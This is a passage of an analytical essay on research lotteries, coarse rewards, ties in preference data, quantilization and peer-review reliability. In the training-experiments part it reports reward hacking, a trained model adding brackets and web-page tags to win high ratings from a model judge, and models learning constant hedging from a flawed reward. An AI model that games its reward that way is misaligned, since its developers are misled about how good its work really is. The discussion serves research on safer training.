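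Reducing bias may be the strongest argument for a lottery, as Casadevall and Fang suggest. A draw treats everyone in it equally, whatever their sex, ethnicity or university. But it cannot correct bias in who reaches the draw. Under the Swiss method, chance decided one award in eight in the fellowship example, so any bias in the scores would still have affected the other seven. In the UK, universities select most of the applications to NERC's scheme before NERC sees them. Broad draws leave less room for bias, but they also lose the most quality when scores are informative. A funder may reasonably accept some loss of quality for the sake of equal treatment, but it should decide how much.

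Supporters also expect lotteries to encourage risky ideas. A draw may fund unusual projects that a panel would have ranked just below the funding cutoff, and applicants who know this may propose bolder work. Both effects depend on risky projects passing the initial review, since an idea that reviewers reject as unsound never enters the draw. None of the field results include a measure of how risky the funded projects were, so the benefit is plausible but unconfirmed.

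Finally, a lottery may reduce the effort that applicants waste on polishing proposals, which Gross and Bergstrom analysed in 2019 (cited in Goldberg et al., 2025). With an ordinary funding line, a slight improvement can move an applicant from no award to a guaranteed one, so every applicant has a reason to keep polishing. If a funder instead randomly selects a third of the applications that pass a threshold, an applicant who reaches it has a one-in-three chance of an award, and further polishing doesn't improve those odds. Some of that polishing might have improved the research, but much of it only helps one applicant overtake another.

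Extra applicants can cancel out the effort a lottery saves. When applications rise from 600 to 1,100, the average effort per application has to fall by about 45% to keep total effort from growing. No one has measured whether it fell that much at the British Academy.

### Legitimacy and expert knowledge

Opponents worry that a lottery makes a funder look as if it isn't doing its job. 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), another Chinese article that draws on the *Nature* feature, reports that the statistician Adrian Barnett and colleagues suggested the idea to Australian funders about a decade ago and got a negative, fearful response. One official worried that the funder would seem not to know what it was doing. Politicians and taxpayers might also object to public money depending on luck.

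In the German survey, 49.6% of applicants preferred the lottery before review and 47.8% preferred ordinary review. Most liked the reduced workload, but only 35% thought the lottery fairer and 25% expected it to fund better proposals. Reviewers were also split almost evenly. In a New Zealand survey that Rachel Heyard and colleagues cite, most applicants accepted random selection. Heyard, who helped build the Swiss model, says in the 2026 coverage that people accept a lottery much more readily when experts make some of the decisions.

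In a 2020 paper discussed by 虎嗅网, the philosopher Baptiste Bedessem objects to lotteries on the more fundamental ground that a project's value depends on how it fits into existing knowledge: which methods it relies on, which open problems it addresses, and whether the field is ready to use its results. Choosing by lottery means forgoing the judgment of experts who know the literature and can weigh these factors.

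This objection is strong against drawing before review but weaker against tie-breaking, because the experts have already used that knowledge in their scores. But scores usually rate each application separately, and may miss what a panel knows about how the applications overlap. If three of the tied applications propose nearly the same experiment, a draw could fund all three, whereas a panel would probably fund one and give the rest of the money to different projects. SNSF panels have some room for such judgement, because they can decide whether to hold a draw and can choose to fund none of the tied applications.

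## Coarser rewards, ties and random choice among model outputs

A funder that draws lots among its top applications stops acting on differences it cannot measure. An AI developer can do the same by coarsening the reward, so that answers too close to tell apart get the same score, or by keeping the scores and choosing at random among the highest-scoring answers.

### Ties in preference data

The Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties, so developers often discard pairs whose outputs are too close. Meta did so when it trained Llama 3, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper had already objected to ignoring ties, because a tie is evidence that the two items are close.

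Rao and Kupper's model gives the judge a threshold of perception, and the judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below it. A second model, published by Davidson in 1970, makes a tie more likely the more evenly matched the items are. If gap = r(A) − r(B), then

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap) + 2ν × e^(−gap/2))

P(tie) = 2ν × e^(−gap/2) × P(A preferred)

The constant ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 0 the model is the same as Bradley-Terry, and at ν = 1 two equally good answers tie half the time.

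For two near-equal answers with a gap of 0.1 and ν = 1, the judge prefers A 26.3% of the time, prefers B 23.8% of the time and calls a tie 50.0% of the time. When the judge chooses, A wins 52.5% of the time, exactly as under Bradley-Terry, so allowing ties doesn't hide the small difference. With a gap of 3, the figures are 67% for A, 3% for B and 30% for a tie. The Rao-Kupper model, set so that equal answers also tie half the time, gives almost identical figures for the near-equal pair but predicts only 11% ties at a gap of 3.

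The labels also affect training differently. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible push, a forced choice of A in the near-equal pair widens the estimated gap with a strength of about 0.48. A tie label narrows it with a strength of only 0.01, because the estimate is already nearly right. If the model had wrongly estimated a gap of 3, the tie label would narrow it with a strength of 0.32.

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They treated the two versions with the most different scores as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version marked as the winner, made the translations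 worse. Adding them as ties, with either tie model, kept quality about the same at a smaller KL divergence. Summarization gave similar results.

Models trained only on clear pairs estimated large gaps between outputs in new pairs that were nearly equal. At one setting, the estimated gaps on these pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with an average gap of 8.2 on clear pairs. Training with Rao-Kupper ties reduced these figures to 1.3 and 2.9, so the arbitrary preferences on nearly equal pairs shrank much more than the justified ones on clear pairs.

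However, keeping the close pairs as ties instead of discarding them improved restraint, not quality. The ties also came from a metric, not people. The evidence on non-attitudes suggests that a person may call a tie because the answers are equal, because the difference is hard to see, or because they have no view. The formulas treat all three as evidence that the answers are close.

### Testing whether equal answers get equal scores

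Most tests of reward models assume that one answer is best. The Ties part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instead has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model gets credit if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one. It gets more credit if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread of scores among the correct ones.

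If three correct answers score 5, 4 and 3 and the best wrong answer scores 0, the reward model passes both tests, since the gap between correct and wrong answers is 3 and the spread among correct answers is 2. But if a training group contains only the three correct answers, group normalization makes that tolerated spread the whole learning signal.

Models that handle ties well do not always do as well on other tasks. In Malik and colleagues' results, the model with the best overall score, 84.1, scored 81.2 on ties, while another scored 90.6 on ties and 80.5 overall. Ties count for a sixth of the overall score. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left them out because they did not fit an evaluation that expects a single correct choice.

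Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that reward models are oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good answers. For a prompt asking for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, one popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who didn't, got −18.8. Because Sock scored above Farah, no cutoff could have separated the right answers from the wrong one, since coarsening can merge scores but can't reorder them.

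They propose two measures. Discriminative ability is how often the better of two answers scores higher by more than a set tolerance. Specificity is how often two equally good answers score within that tolerance. In their basic theory, answers fall into classes of equal quality, and the reward model's errors are always smaller than half the distance between neighbouring classes. The raw scores put the classes in the right order but still give equal answers different scores. Whatever the tolerance, the average of the two measures cannot exceed 5/6 for neighbouring classes. A pass mark halfway between two classes achieves a perfect 1 on both measures.

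This result assumes that quality comes in steps. That is reasonable for quiz answers, which are either correct or incorrect, but two excellent essays may differ slightly in quality, and treating them as tied discards that difference. The result also assumes that errors never cross a class boundary, which is optimistic.

### Rounding, capping and clustering

The simplest ways to coarsen a score are to round it, cap it at a maximum or turn it into pass or fail. Each requires the developer to choose cutoffs in advance. Viswanathan and colleagues instead base the cutoffs on the reward model's uncertainty. They run the reward model four times on each answer, each time with a random 2% of its units switched off, and treat the variation between runs as the error in the score. They then calculate the probability that two answers' rewards are within a distance Δ of each other, and put answers in the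 same cluster only if this probability exceeds a required level for every pair in the cluster. Finally, they give the clusters whole-number rewards in order.

For one reward model, two answers could share a cluster only if there was at least an 80% chance that their true scores differed by less than Δ = 10. Suppose two answers' scores differ by 6 and each score has a standard deviation of 2. The chance that the true difference is under 10 is about 92%, so the answers can share a cluster. If the scores differ by 9, the chance is about 64%, so they can't.

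The table shows the effect on the RewardBench 2 ties, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

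Clustering improved specificity for all four models, but for GRM and ArmoRM it also merged many right answers with wrong ones. A pass mark at the median did worse at telling answers apart, with a discriminative ability of only 66% to 68%. It passes half the answers to every prompt, however many deserve to pass. Clustering lowered every model's score on the benchmark's official measure, with Skywork V1 falling from 80.2 to 69.8, because a single tie between a right answer and a wrong one fails the question.

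Switching off units shows how uncertain a reward model is, but it does not reveal the model's biases. A model that confidently favors long answers will give them similar scores in all four runs, and if the preference is large enough, long answers will still rank higher after clustering.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor called random choice among top-scoring outputs quantilization. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes it as a way to limit the harm from an incomplete measure of success. A quantilizer takes outputs from a base distribution, which could be the starting model's, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

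A q-quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm from anything the score overlooks is at most 1/q times what the base distribution would have caused. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know what is wrong with the score. If one in 10,000 outputs from the base distribution is dangerous, a 0.1-quantilizer produces a dangerous output at most once in 1,000 times, even if the score ranks it first. A method that always takes the highest score could produce it every time.

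Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy with this guarantee. If a strategy makes some output more than 1/q times as likely, all the hidden harm might be in that output, and the bound would fail. A strategy within this limit therefore gets the highest expected score by making the best-scoring outputs 1/q times as likely and dropping the rest.

Best-of-10 has the same worst-case bound as a 0.1-quantilizer, since an output can't win unless it is one of the ten drawn. But if the scores are accurate, its winner has an expected rank of 10/11, or about 0.91, while the quantilizer's choice averages 0.95. A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing a batch of outputs and picking at random from the best-scoring share, as a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests. With 160 answers, the developer would pick randomly from the top 16, which is in effect a partial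 lottery.

In the earlier example, one answer in 100 contained an invented source, the judge always ranked such answers first, and the best of 256 answers had an expected quality of −0.71. With a 0.1-quantilizer, only a tenth of the chosen answers contain an invented source, and the rest come from roughly the top eleventh of ordinary answers. This raises expected quality to about 1.52, however many answers the developer draws to form the ranking. The choice of q is critical, because a 0.01-quantilizer would choose only answers with invented sources.

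*When to use quantilization* sets out how to choose it. If the base distribution's average hidden loss is k, and hidden effects can only make things worse, then

guaranteed value = average score of the top fraction q − k/q

Suppose scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations. With a hidden loss of 0.01, the guarantee peaks at about 1.94 when q is around 2.5%. With a hidden loss of 0.1, the best q is nearly 20% and the guarantee is only about 0.90. If the possible loss from any single output has a known limit, picking the highest score may give a better guarantee. If hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee, because dropping low-scoring outputs might remove large hidden benefits.

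The bound is of little use when ordinary outputs are already risky, because it still allows ten times their harm. It also weakens over repeated choices. An agent that quantilizes each of two steps separately with q = 0.1 can make a harmful pair of steps 100 times as likely, and over ten steps the factor is 10 billion. Ranking whole sequences of steps would restore the original bound, but the developer would then have to judge them.

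### When the top tenth ties

A commenter on *When to use quantilization* asked whether quantilization amounts to pass/fail grading or a cap on rewards. It nearly does for a language model trained with a KL penalty. Such training weights outputs by e^(score/β), so outputs with the same score keep their original odds relative to one another. As β gets smaller, outputs below the cap disappear and the model becomes a quantilizer, sampling from the outputs at the cap in the same proportions as the starting model would.

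The cost can be calculated in the setting that Zhang and colleagues use, where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The calculation is not theirs. Their theorem assumes that scores are spread evenly as well, and a cap breaks this, so the KL divergence has to be worked out again. Suppose the reward equals true quality up to 0.9, every output above that gets 0.9, and 1/β = 100. Relative to the weight of an output at the cap, the top tenth has a total weight of 0.1 and everything below it has a total weight of 0.01. The trained model therefore produces an output from the top tenth 10 times out of 11, with an average quality of 0.95. The remaining outputs lie just under the cap and average 0.89:

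10/11 × 0.95 + 1/11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.9445

The KL divergence is about 2.1. With harder training, quality would approach 0.95 and the divergence would approach ln 10, or about 2.3. The table compares these results with those for three kinds of fine score that also rank everything below the top tenth correctly. The last column shows the results of training on each fine score only until the KL divergence reaches 2.1.

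| Scores within the top tenth | Quality at 1/β = 100 | KL divergence | Quality at a KL of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.990 | 3.6 | 0.956 |
| All tied | 0.945 | 2.1 | 0.945 |
| Pure noise | 0.950 | 3.6 | 0.940 |
| Reversed order | 0.910 | 3.6 | 0.925 |

In the third row, the noise is fixed for each output, so a given answer always gets the same meaningless score. Training then moves the model another 1.5 units of KL divergence toward answers that happen to score high, for almost no gain. If the judge's errors changed each time it scored an answer, they would average out over a long run, and the model would end up much as it does with tied scores.

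Most real scores contain both signal and noise. Suppose expected quality within the top tenth rises linearly with the score. At a KL divergence of 2.1, the tie is better than the fine score only if the correlation between score and quality in that band is below about 0.28, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.08. A single reviewer's scores for screened answers had a reliability of 0.11 in the earlier example, so even those would be slightly better than a tie. If there is no penalty for moving further from the starting model, a score with any clearly positive correlation is better than a tie.

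Coarser rewards therefore help when fine scores within the band are almost meaningless or consistently wrong, and when moving away from the starting model is risky. The correlation between fine scores and quality has to hold for the outputs the model will produce after training, not only for those it produces now.

A cap helps most when a few bad outputs get top scores. In the earlier case, where the best 1% and worst 1% of outputs swapped scores, a fine reward gave an expected quality of about 0.36. With the cap, the worst 1% make up only about 9% of the trained model's outputs, and expected quality is about 0.85. Capping the score at the top tenth lowers expected quality by about 0.045 if the score is accurate but raises it by almost 0.5 if the score has this fault, so the cap is worth using if such faults are at all likely.

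All of this describes the theoretical end point of training. A real run can drift towards a few of the tied outputs by chance, and the reward does not correct this drift, so the KL penalty still matters.

### Training experiments

Viswanathan and colleagues built deliberately flawed reward models from preference pairs that mostly favored following instructions, but 10% or 20% of which favored hedging words such as "possibly". They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either the raw rewards or rewards coarsened by clustering. When 20% of the pairs favored hedging, the model trained on raw rewards learned to hedge constantly and got worse at following instructions. Clustering the rewards reduced the hedging and preserved performance at following instructions.

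Clipping the extreme 20% of scores worked well with the 10% mixture but very badly with the 20% mixture. Clipping removes differences only among scores beyond the cutoff, so a fault that also affects middling scores can still influence training.

They then used the four reward models from the earlier table on a mixture of instructions, mathematics and ordinary chat prompts. With a weak KL penalty, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 39.5% with GRM's raw scores and 45.9% with its clustered ones. With ArmoRM, it was 19.1% with raw scores and 38.0% with clustered ones. But the model had scored 47.2% before any training, so in these cases coarsening mostly limited the damage. With the two Skywork models, whose raw scores had not harmed the model, the difference was small and did not consistently favour raw or clustered scores.

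Of 24 comparisons, Viswanathan and colleagues count 10 as improvements of more than one standard deviation and none as significant declines. One standard deviation is a weak standard with three runs per condition. With Skywork V2 and a strong KL penalty, average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one clustered run failed and began answering the examples in its prompt instead of the question. That failure made the results so variable that the drop did not count as significant. Failures of this kind were more common with raw rewards. In these results, clustering helped when the reward model was poor and did little when it was good. Clustering also made training about 15% slower.

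A model can still exploit its judge when the rating scale has only a few levels. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model with access to the correct answers rated responses to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5, and the rating served as the reward. Without any restraint on training, the ratings rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early. The trained model had learned to add extra brackets and web-page tags, which earned high ratings. A coarser scale protects only against errors smaller than its steps, and these errors were large enough to move an answer up a whole level.

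*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a pass mark with finer grades. Group comparison can reward a wrong answer for being less bad than the others in its group. If four wrong answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1, their mean is −1.75, and the last one gets a positive advantage of 0.75. CoRPO compares each answer with the group mean or a fixed standard of correctness, whichever is higher. If the standard is 0, all four wrong answers get negative advantages. Models trained this way on coding did better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and those trained this way on mathematics did better on coding. However, once a group's mean is above the standard, the method is ordinary GRPO, so it doesn't address small differences between excellent answers.

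None of these experiments isolates such answers. They show that coarser rewards can make training safer under a faulty reward model, but it remains unknown whether the benefit comes from ties among the top answers or from ties among middling and poor ones.

### What coarsening costs

A coarse score discards information that averaging could have recovered. Suppose a developer wants to detect a small difference between two models' average quality, and the judge's errors are random and normally distributed. Pass/fail verdicts with the pass mark in the middle of the range keep about 64% of the information in the full scores, so the developer needs 157 verdicts to match 100 full scores. If only the top tenth pass, 34% remains and the developer needs more than 290. Rounding loses much less information. In the AIBS grant data, a single reviewer's score was typically off by 0.62 points on a five-point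 scale, and rounding such scores to whole points would raise their error variance by only about a fifth.

Cutoffs can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in advantage. In the earlier example of group normalization, eight nearly equal outputs scored from 0.797 to 0.804. Rounding to one decimal place gives all of them 0.8, so none gains an advantage. If they had scored from 0.846 to 0.853, four would have rounded to 0.8 and four to 0.9, and their advantages would have been −1 and +1. Rounding makes it rarer for such small differences to matter, but a difference of 0.001 across a cutoff still has nearly the effect of a large one.

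When every output in a group gets the same reward, the group contributes nothing to learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with rewards, describes a pass/fail reward as two plateaus with a cliff between them and calls the resulting loss of signal its most repeated failure. If a model passes half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight outputs are all passes or all failures. That share rises to 43% at a pass rate of 90%, and to 92% at a pass rate of 99%. The guide allows pass/fail rewards when the task itself is pass or fail and the model already succeeds sometimes. Otherwise it recommends continuous rewards, ideally ones that measure the goal itself, such as how far a predicted region in an image overlaps the correct one.

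Partial credit helps when every solution in a group fails, because the failures can then have different scores. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares rewards for the final answer, rewards for the share of correct steps, and mixtures of the two. A solution with three of four steps correct and a wrong answer gets 0 for the answer, 0.75 for the steps and 0.375 from an equal mixture. Flawless solutions still tie, because each has every step right.

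That tie is harmless if the solutions are equally good, but it limits improvement if they are not. In the calculation above, training on the capped reward never takes quality past 0.95, whereas a correct ranking reaches 0.99. A developer can raise the pass mark as the model improves, but then needs a judge that can tell which outputs deserve to pass at the new level. Raising the mark also weakens the protection against hidden harm. If the mark rises from the top 10% of the starting model's outputs to the top 1%, the bound on hidden harm rises from 10 times the starting level to 100 times.

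### Coarse grades and effort

People, unlike outputs, react to how others will grade them. The same commenter on quantilization gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If every extra point earns money, all teachers have a reason to teach to the test. If pay depends only on reaching a pass mark, good teachers who expect to reach it can teach properly, while bad teachers still have a reason to game it. The example works only if good teachers care about real learning as well as pay.

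In *Grading exams* (2010), Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos model students who care mainly about their rank in class, and find that broad grades often motivate them better than exact marks. Suppose a strong student scores 80 without working and 90 with work, while a weak student scores 60 without working and 70 with work. With exact marks, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to work. If scores of 85 and above get an A and lower scores get a B, the strong student has to work to rank above the weak one.

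When abilities differ widely, the best absolute scale in *Grading Exams* is always coarse. An earlier version of the paper adds that the scale should award fewer A's than there are top students, so that even the best of them keep competing. It also recommends an absolute scale over a fixed share of A's if everyone knows how able the students are. These results come from a model and depend on students caring more about status than about the marks themselves.

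Coarse grades can increase effort, which seems to contradict the argument that a lottery above a threshold reduces the effort applicants put into polishing proposals. But the effect depends on where people stand relative to the threshold, because a coarse grade weakens the incentive for anyone safely above it and strengthens the incentive for anyone who could just reach it. A funder that sees polishing as waste should therefore set a threshold that many good applicants can clear comfortably, while a teacher who wants more work from the best students should set one that they might miss.

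Coarse grades can also change who takes part. Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen consider certifiers that measure quality finely but report only a grade (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When is coarse grading better?*, 2018). Someone who expects 73 out of 100 may not want the number published, but might apply for a certificate that says only "Pass". The public then learns less about each applicant, but more people apply, and in some circumstances the public learns the most from a simple pass or fail.

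## Ways to rank the best work more reliably

Using lotteries or coarse scores means accepting that reviewers cannot rank the best work precisely. The alternative is to improve the ranking by changing how many people judge, who they are or how they judge. These changes have to make the ranking more valid as well as more repeatable, because reviewers can also agree more closely by sharing a mistake.

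In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) used a model of conference reviewing, fitted to the two NeurIPS experiments, to simulate reviewers who all share a preference for polished presentation that is unrelated to quality. This preference raised the overlap between two committees' lists of accepted papers from about 50% to 56%, but it made their choices worse. The acceptance rate for papers whose true rank was between the top 3% and the top 10% fell from 75% to 66%. Nobody has measured how strong this preference is among real reviewers, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

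### More reviewers

Adding reviewers reduces random error without changing what reviewers value. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes eight reviewers if a single reviewer's reliability is 0.34, the NIH figure for the full range of applications. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.1, which is plausible among the best applications, reaching 0.8 takes 36 reviewers.

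In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used an experiment in which 412 scientists scored 48 NIH proposals, about 26 scientists per proposal. NIH eventually funded all 48 projects, but for half of them the scientists read an earlier version that NIH had turned down, so the proposals ranged from middling to excellent. The average of three reviewers' overall scores had an estimated reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Both figures imply that a single reviewer's score has a reliability of about 0.08, so reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers.

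Reviewers agreed most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting past grants and publications. Different people can do that consistently, but the counts may not be very informative about the project. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers. A funder that gave more weight to the criteria on which reviewers agree would rank proposals more reliably, but partly by favouring established researchers.

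NHMRC's *Report of the work of the Peer Review Analysis Committee* shows how much work one extra assessor per application can add. In 2021, NHMRC, Australia's main public funder of medical research, went from four to five assessors per application in one of its large schemes. It needed 136 more assessors than the year before, despite receiving almost 400 fewer applications, and the extra reviews took an estimated 329 days of assessors' time. If a single assessor's reliability was about 0.34, as in the early-career part of another NHMRC scheme, the fifth assessor raised their combined reliability only from 0.67 to 0.72.

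Correcting for leniency could do more at almost no cost. Differences in leniency accounted for 17% to 26% of the variance in that other scheme, much more than the Norwegian results suggest. Removing these differences completely would raise the reliability of five early-career assessors from about 0.72 to 0.79. But any real correction is imperfect, because an assessor who gives low scores may have received weak applications. When NHMRC recalculated the results after giving every assessor's scores the same average and spread, the outcome changed for about 5% to 6% of applications, and NHMRC could not tell whether the new outcomes were better. Discarding extreme scores would not solve the problem either, since most of the scores that decided an application's outcome were not extreme.

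Extra reviews help least when someone other than the reviewers makes the final choice. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, eight reviews per paper instead of three raise the acceptance rate of papers in the 3–10% band from 74% to 90%, but take nearly three times as many hours. A paper in the true top 0.5% becomes a spotlight or an oral 37% of the time with three reviews and only 43% with eight, because the chairs who choose these papers add noise. Choosing by the reviewers' average score would raise the 37% to 66% with no extra reviews. However, everything the chairs add counts as noise in this model, including any good reasons for preferring a paper of wide interest.

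### Discussion

Panels usually discuss applications to settle disagreements. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) tested whether discussion makes the result depend less on which reviewers are on the panel. The study recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four panels, which scored applications from the same pool of 25. Each panel assigned three reviewers to each application it scored. The table separates the panel figures given earlier into stages. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

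| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion may have lowered agreement between panels because averaging three independent scores cancels part of each reviewer's error. If all three adopt one person's view during the discussion, the average contains that person's error in full.

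For example, the reviewers assigned to one application in two panels started with the same average, 3.0 on the NIH's nine-point scale, where lower is better. In one panel, the three reviewers were about to settle on 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three moved to 5, and the application finished with a panel score of 50. In the other panel, the reviewers' average stayed at 3, and the final score was 30.

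Range restriction may explain part of the drop in agreement between panels, because panels discuss only the better half of their applications and the rest never get a final score. But Pier and colleagues also looked at only the 12 applications that two or more panels had discussed. The gap between the highest and lowest panel averages, based on the assigned reviewers' scores, grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after it (p = 0.051). Twelve applications are too few to be sure that discussion increased disagreement between panels, but there is no sign that it reduced it. They also cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability.

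The researchers counted 71 moments when someone justified a score or challenged another reviewer's. According to Carnes and Pier, panels with more of this talk converged more (a correlation of 0.98), although four panels are far too few to establish that. They suggest training chairs to keep each panel close to the scale's official meaning. This might stop panels from making up their own standards, but it would not help when the panels disagree about the science.

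Discussion can still improve a decision if one reviewer has found a flaw that the others missed, but agreement within the panel is no evidence that this has happened.

### Ranking instead of rating

A reviewer who ranks applications doesn't need a fixed idea of what "excellent" means. Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, compared ranking with rating on 3,156 applications to Canada's national funder of health research. Usually five reviewers graded each application. Each reviewer then ranked all the applications they had graded, starting from the grades and breaking any ties.

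In the first phase, reviewers judged the applicants' records, and a single reviewer's reliability was 0.54 for ratings and 0.59 for rankings. The top third went on to a second phase, where new reviewers judged the research plans. A single reviewer's reliability there was 0.25 for ratings and 0.38 for rankings, so ranking improved reliability more among applications that had already passed a selection. At the second-phase values, five reviewers who rank are as reliable as about nine who rate.

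Reviewers had to break ties for 28% of their second-phase applications, and Tamblyn and colleagues think this helped by making them look for finer differences. But breaking ties raises reliability only if different reviewers break them the same way. Ranking also removes the effect of reviewers' leniency. If leniency accounted for as much of the variance as it did in Australia, removing it would by itself raise the Canadian figure from 0.25 to between 0.30 and 0.34. Adjusted ratings could then provide perhaps half of the gain.

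The study had no independent measure of quality, so we can't tell whether the rankings were more accurate than the ratings. It did compare applicants with similar publication records. In the first phase, women's ratings were about 0.15 standard deviations lower than men's, while the gap in rankings was about 0.09 and was not statistically significant. In the second phase, early-career researchers scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower with either method. If that gap is a bias, ranking reproduces it more reliably but does not reduce it.

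Ranking can place a good application low because the reviewer's other applications happened to be better. It also does not always reduce disagreement. At the ALMA observatory in Chile, astronomers who apply for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) uses more than 160,000 reviews to compare this system with the earlier expert panels. According to a summary by Arbuzov and colleagues, the applicants' rankings varied about as much as panel members' scores did before discussion.

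Its main advantage may be speed. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that authors sort short summaries of other people's papers, ten at a time, and that only the top 30% of submissions get full reviews. Sorting takes about six minutes per summary, so each paper could have 20 judgements. In their simulation, 95.5% of papers in the 3–10% band are then accepted, using 3.4 hours of expert time per submission instead of six. This assumes that placing a summary is as accurate as a full review, which nobody has tested. If placing a summary is three times as noisy, the figure drops to 85.8%, still above today's 74%. It drops to 81.5% if part of the noise is common to everyone who reads a given paper, because averaging 20 judgements doesn't remove shared noise.

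### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know their work better than any reviewer, but they have an incentive to praise it. Asking them to rank several of their own papers partly avoids this problem, since they cannot put every paper first. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried this in 2023, and *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) followed up on the experiment. Just after the submission deadline, all authors with more than one submission were asked by email to rank them by quality, and 1,342 authors ranked a total of 2,592 papers.

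The researchers then counted citations from July 2023 to November 2024 and compared each author's highest-ranked paper with the lowest-ranked one. They did the same with review scores. The table covers the 280 authors with at least two accepted papers. The last column is recalculated from the published averages to leave out one paper with 979 citations.

| Papers compared by | Average citations, higher paper | Average citations, lower paper | Difference | Difference without the most-cited paper |
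|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 13.5 | about 10 |
| Final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 7.9 | about 11 |

The evidence that authors predict citations better than reviewers is firmer for rejected papers than for accepted ones. Rejected papers that authors ranked first averaged 12.4 citations and those they ranked last averaged 6.4, while those with the highest and lowest review scores averaged 10.0 and 9.2. Among accepted papers, authors also appear to predict citations much better, but that result depends on a single paper, which its authors had ranked first and which had a lower review score than their other submissions. Without that paper, authors and reviewers do about equally well.

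The authors' rankings also contain information that the review scores lack. When Su and colleagues compared papers with similar scores, the ones that their authors preferred had more citations. Su and colleagues suggest that authors understand how original their work is and where it could lead, whereas reviewers are short of time and tend to reward improvements on benchmarks. Each ranking also compares papers by the same author, which removes much of the effect of field and reputation.

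Authors may partly be predicting which papers will get attention, though, and may help to create that attention. An author can keep promoting a favourite paper for months, although leaving out self-citations didn't change the result and the preferred papers had not appeared online noticeably earlier. More than a quarter of the submissions were public before the deadline, so some authors may already have known which of their papers people liked.

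To use an author's ranking of their own papers, a conference has to combine it with review scores, because the ranking cannot show whether one author's best paper is better than another's. The Isotonic Mechanism changes the scores as little as needed to fit the author's order. If the author ranks paper A above paper B but reviewers give A a 5 and B a 7, both scores become 6.

In 2023 the rankings did not affect decisions, so authors had nothing to gain by lying. Once rankings count, whether authors benefit from lying depends on what they want. Suppose reviewers give A 8 and B 4. An author who truthfully ranks A first keeps those scores, while one who ranks B first gets 6 for both. If a paper needs a 6 to get in, lying gets both papers accepted instead of one. If the author wants an award that requires an 8, lying costs A its chance. The proof that authors do best by ranking honestly assumes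 that each extra point is worth at least as much to them as the one before. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) argues that this assumption is natural for awards, but it fits an acceptance cutoff poorly.

In 2026, ICML gave the rankings a limited official role, using them to flag papers whose review scores differ sharply from their authors' rankings. Even this might tempt an author to rank a weaker paper first in the hope of getting it a second look. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) warns that some authors would try to game the mechanism, and notes that it doesn't help people with only one submission. It proposes asking reviewers instead to rank the papers they have scored, and using those rankings to make the same correction. A related worry is that authors with many papers would benefit most. The researchers behind the ICML experiment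 reply in *Rejoinder* (2026) that a more accurate score is not in itself an advantage.

### Rubrics refined on strong answers

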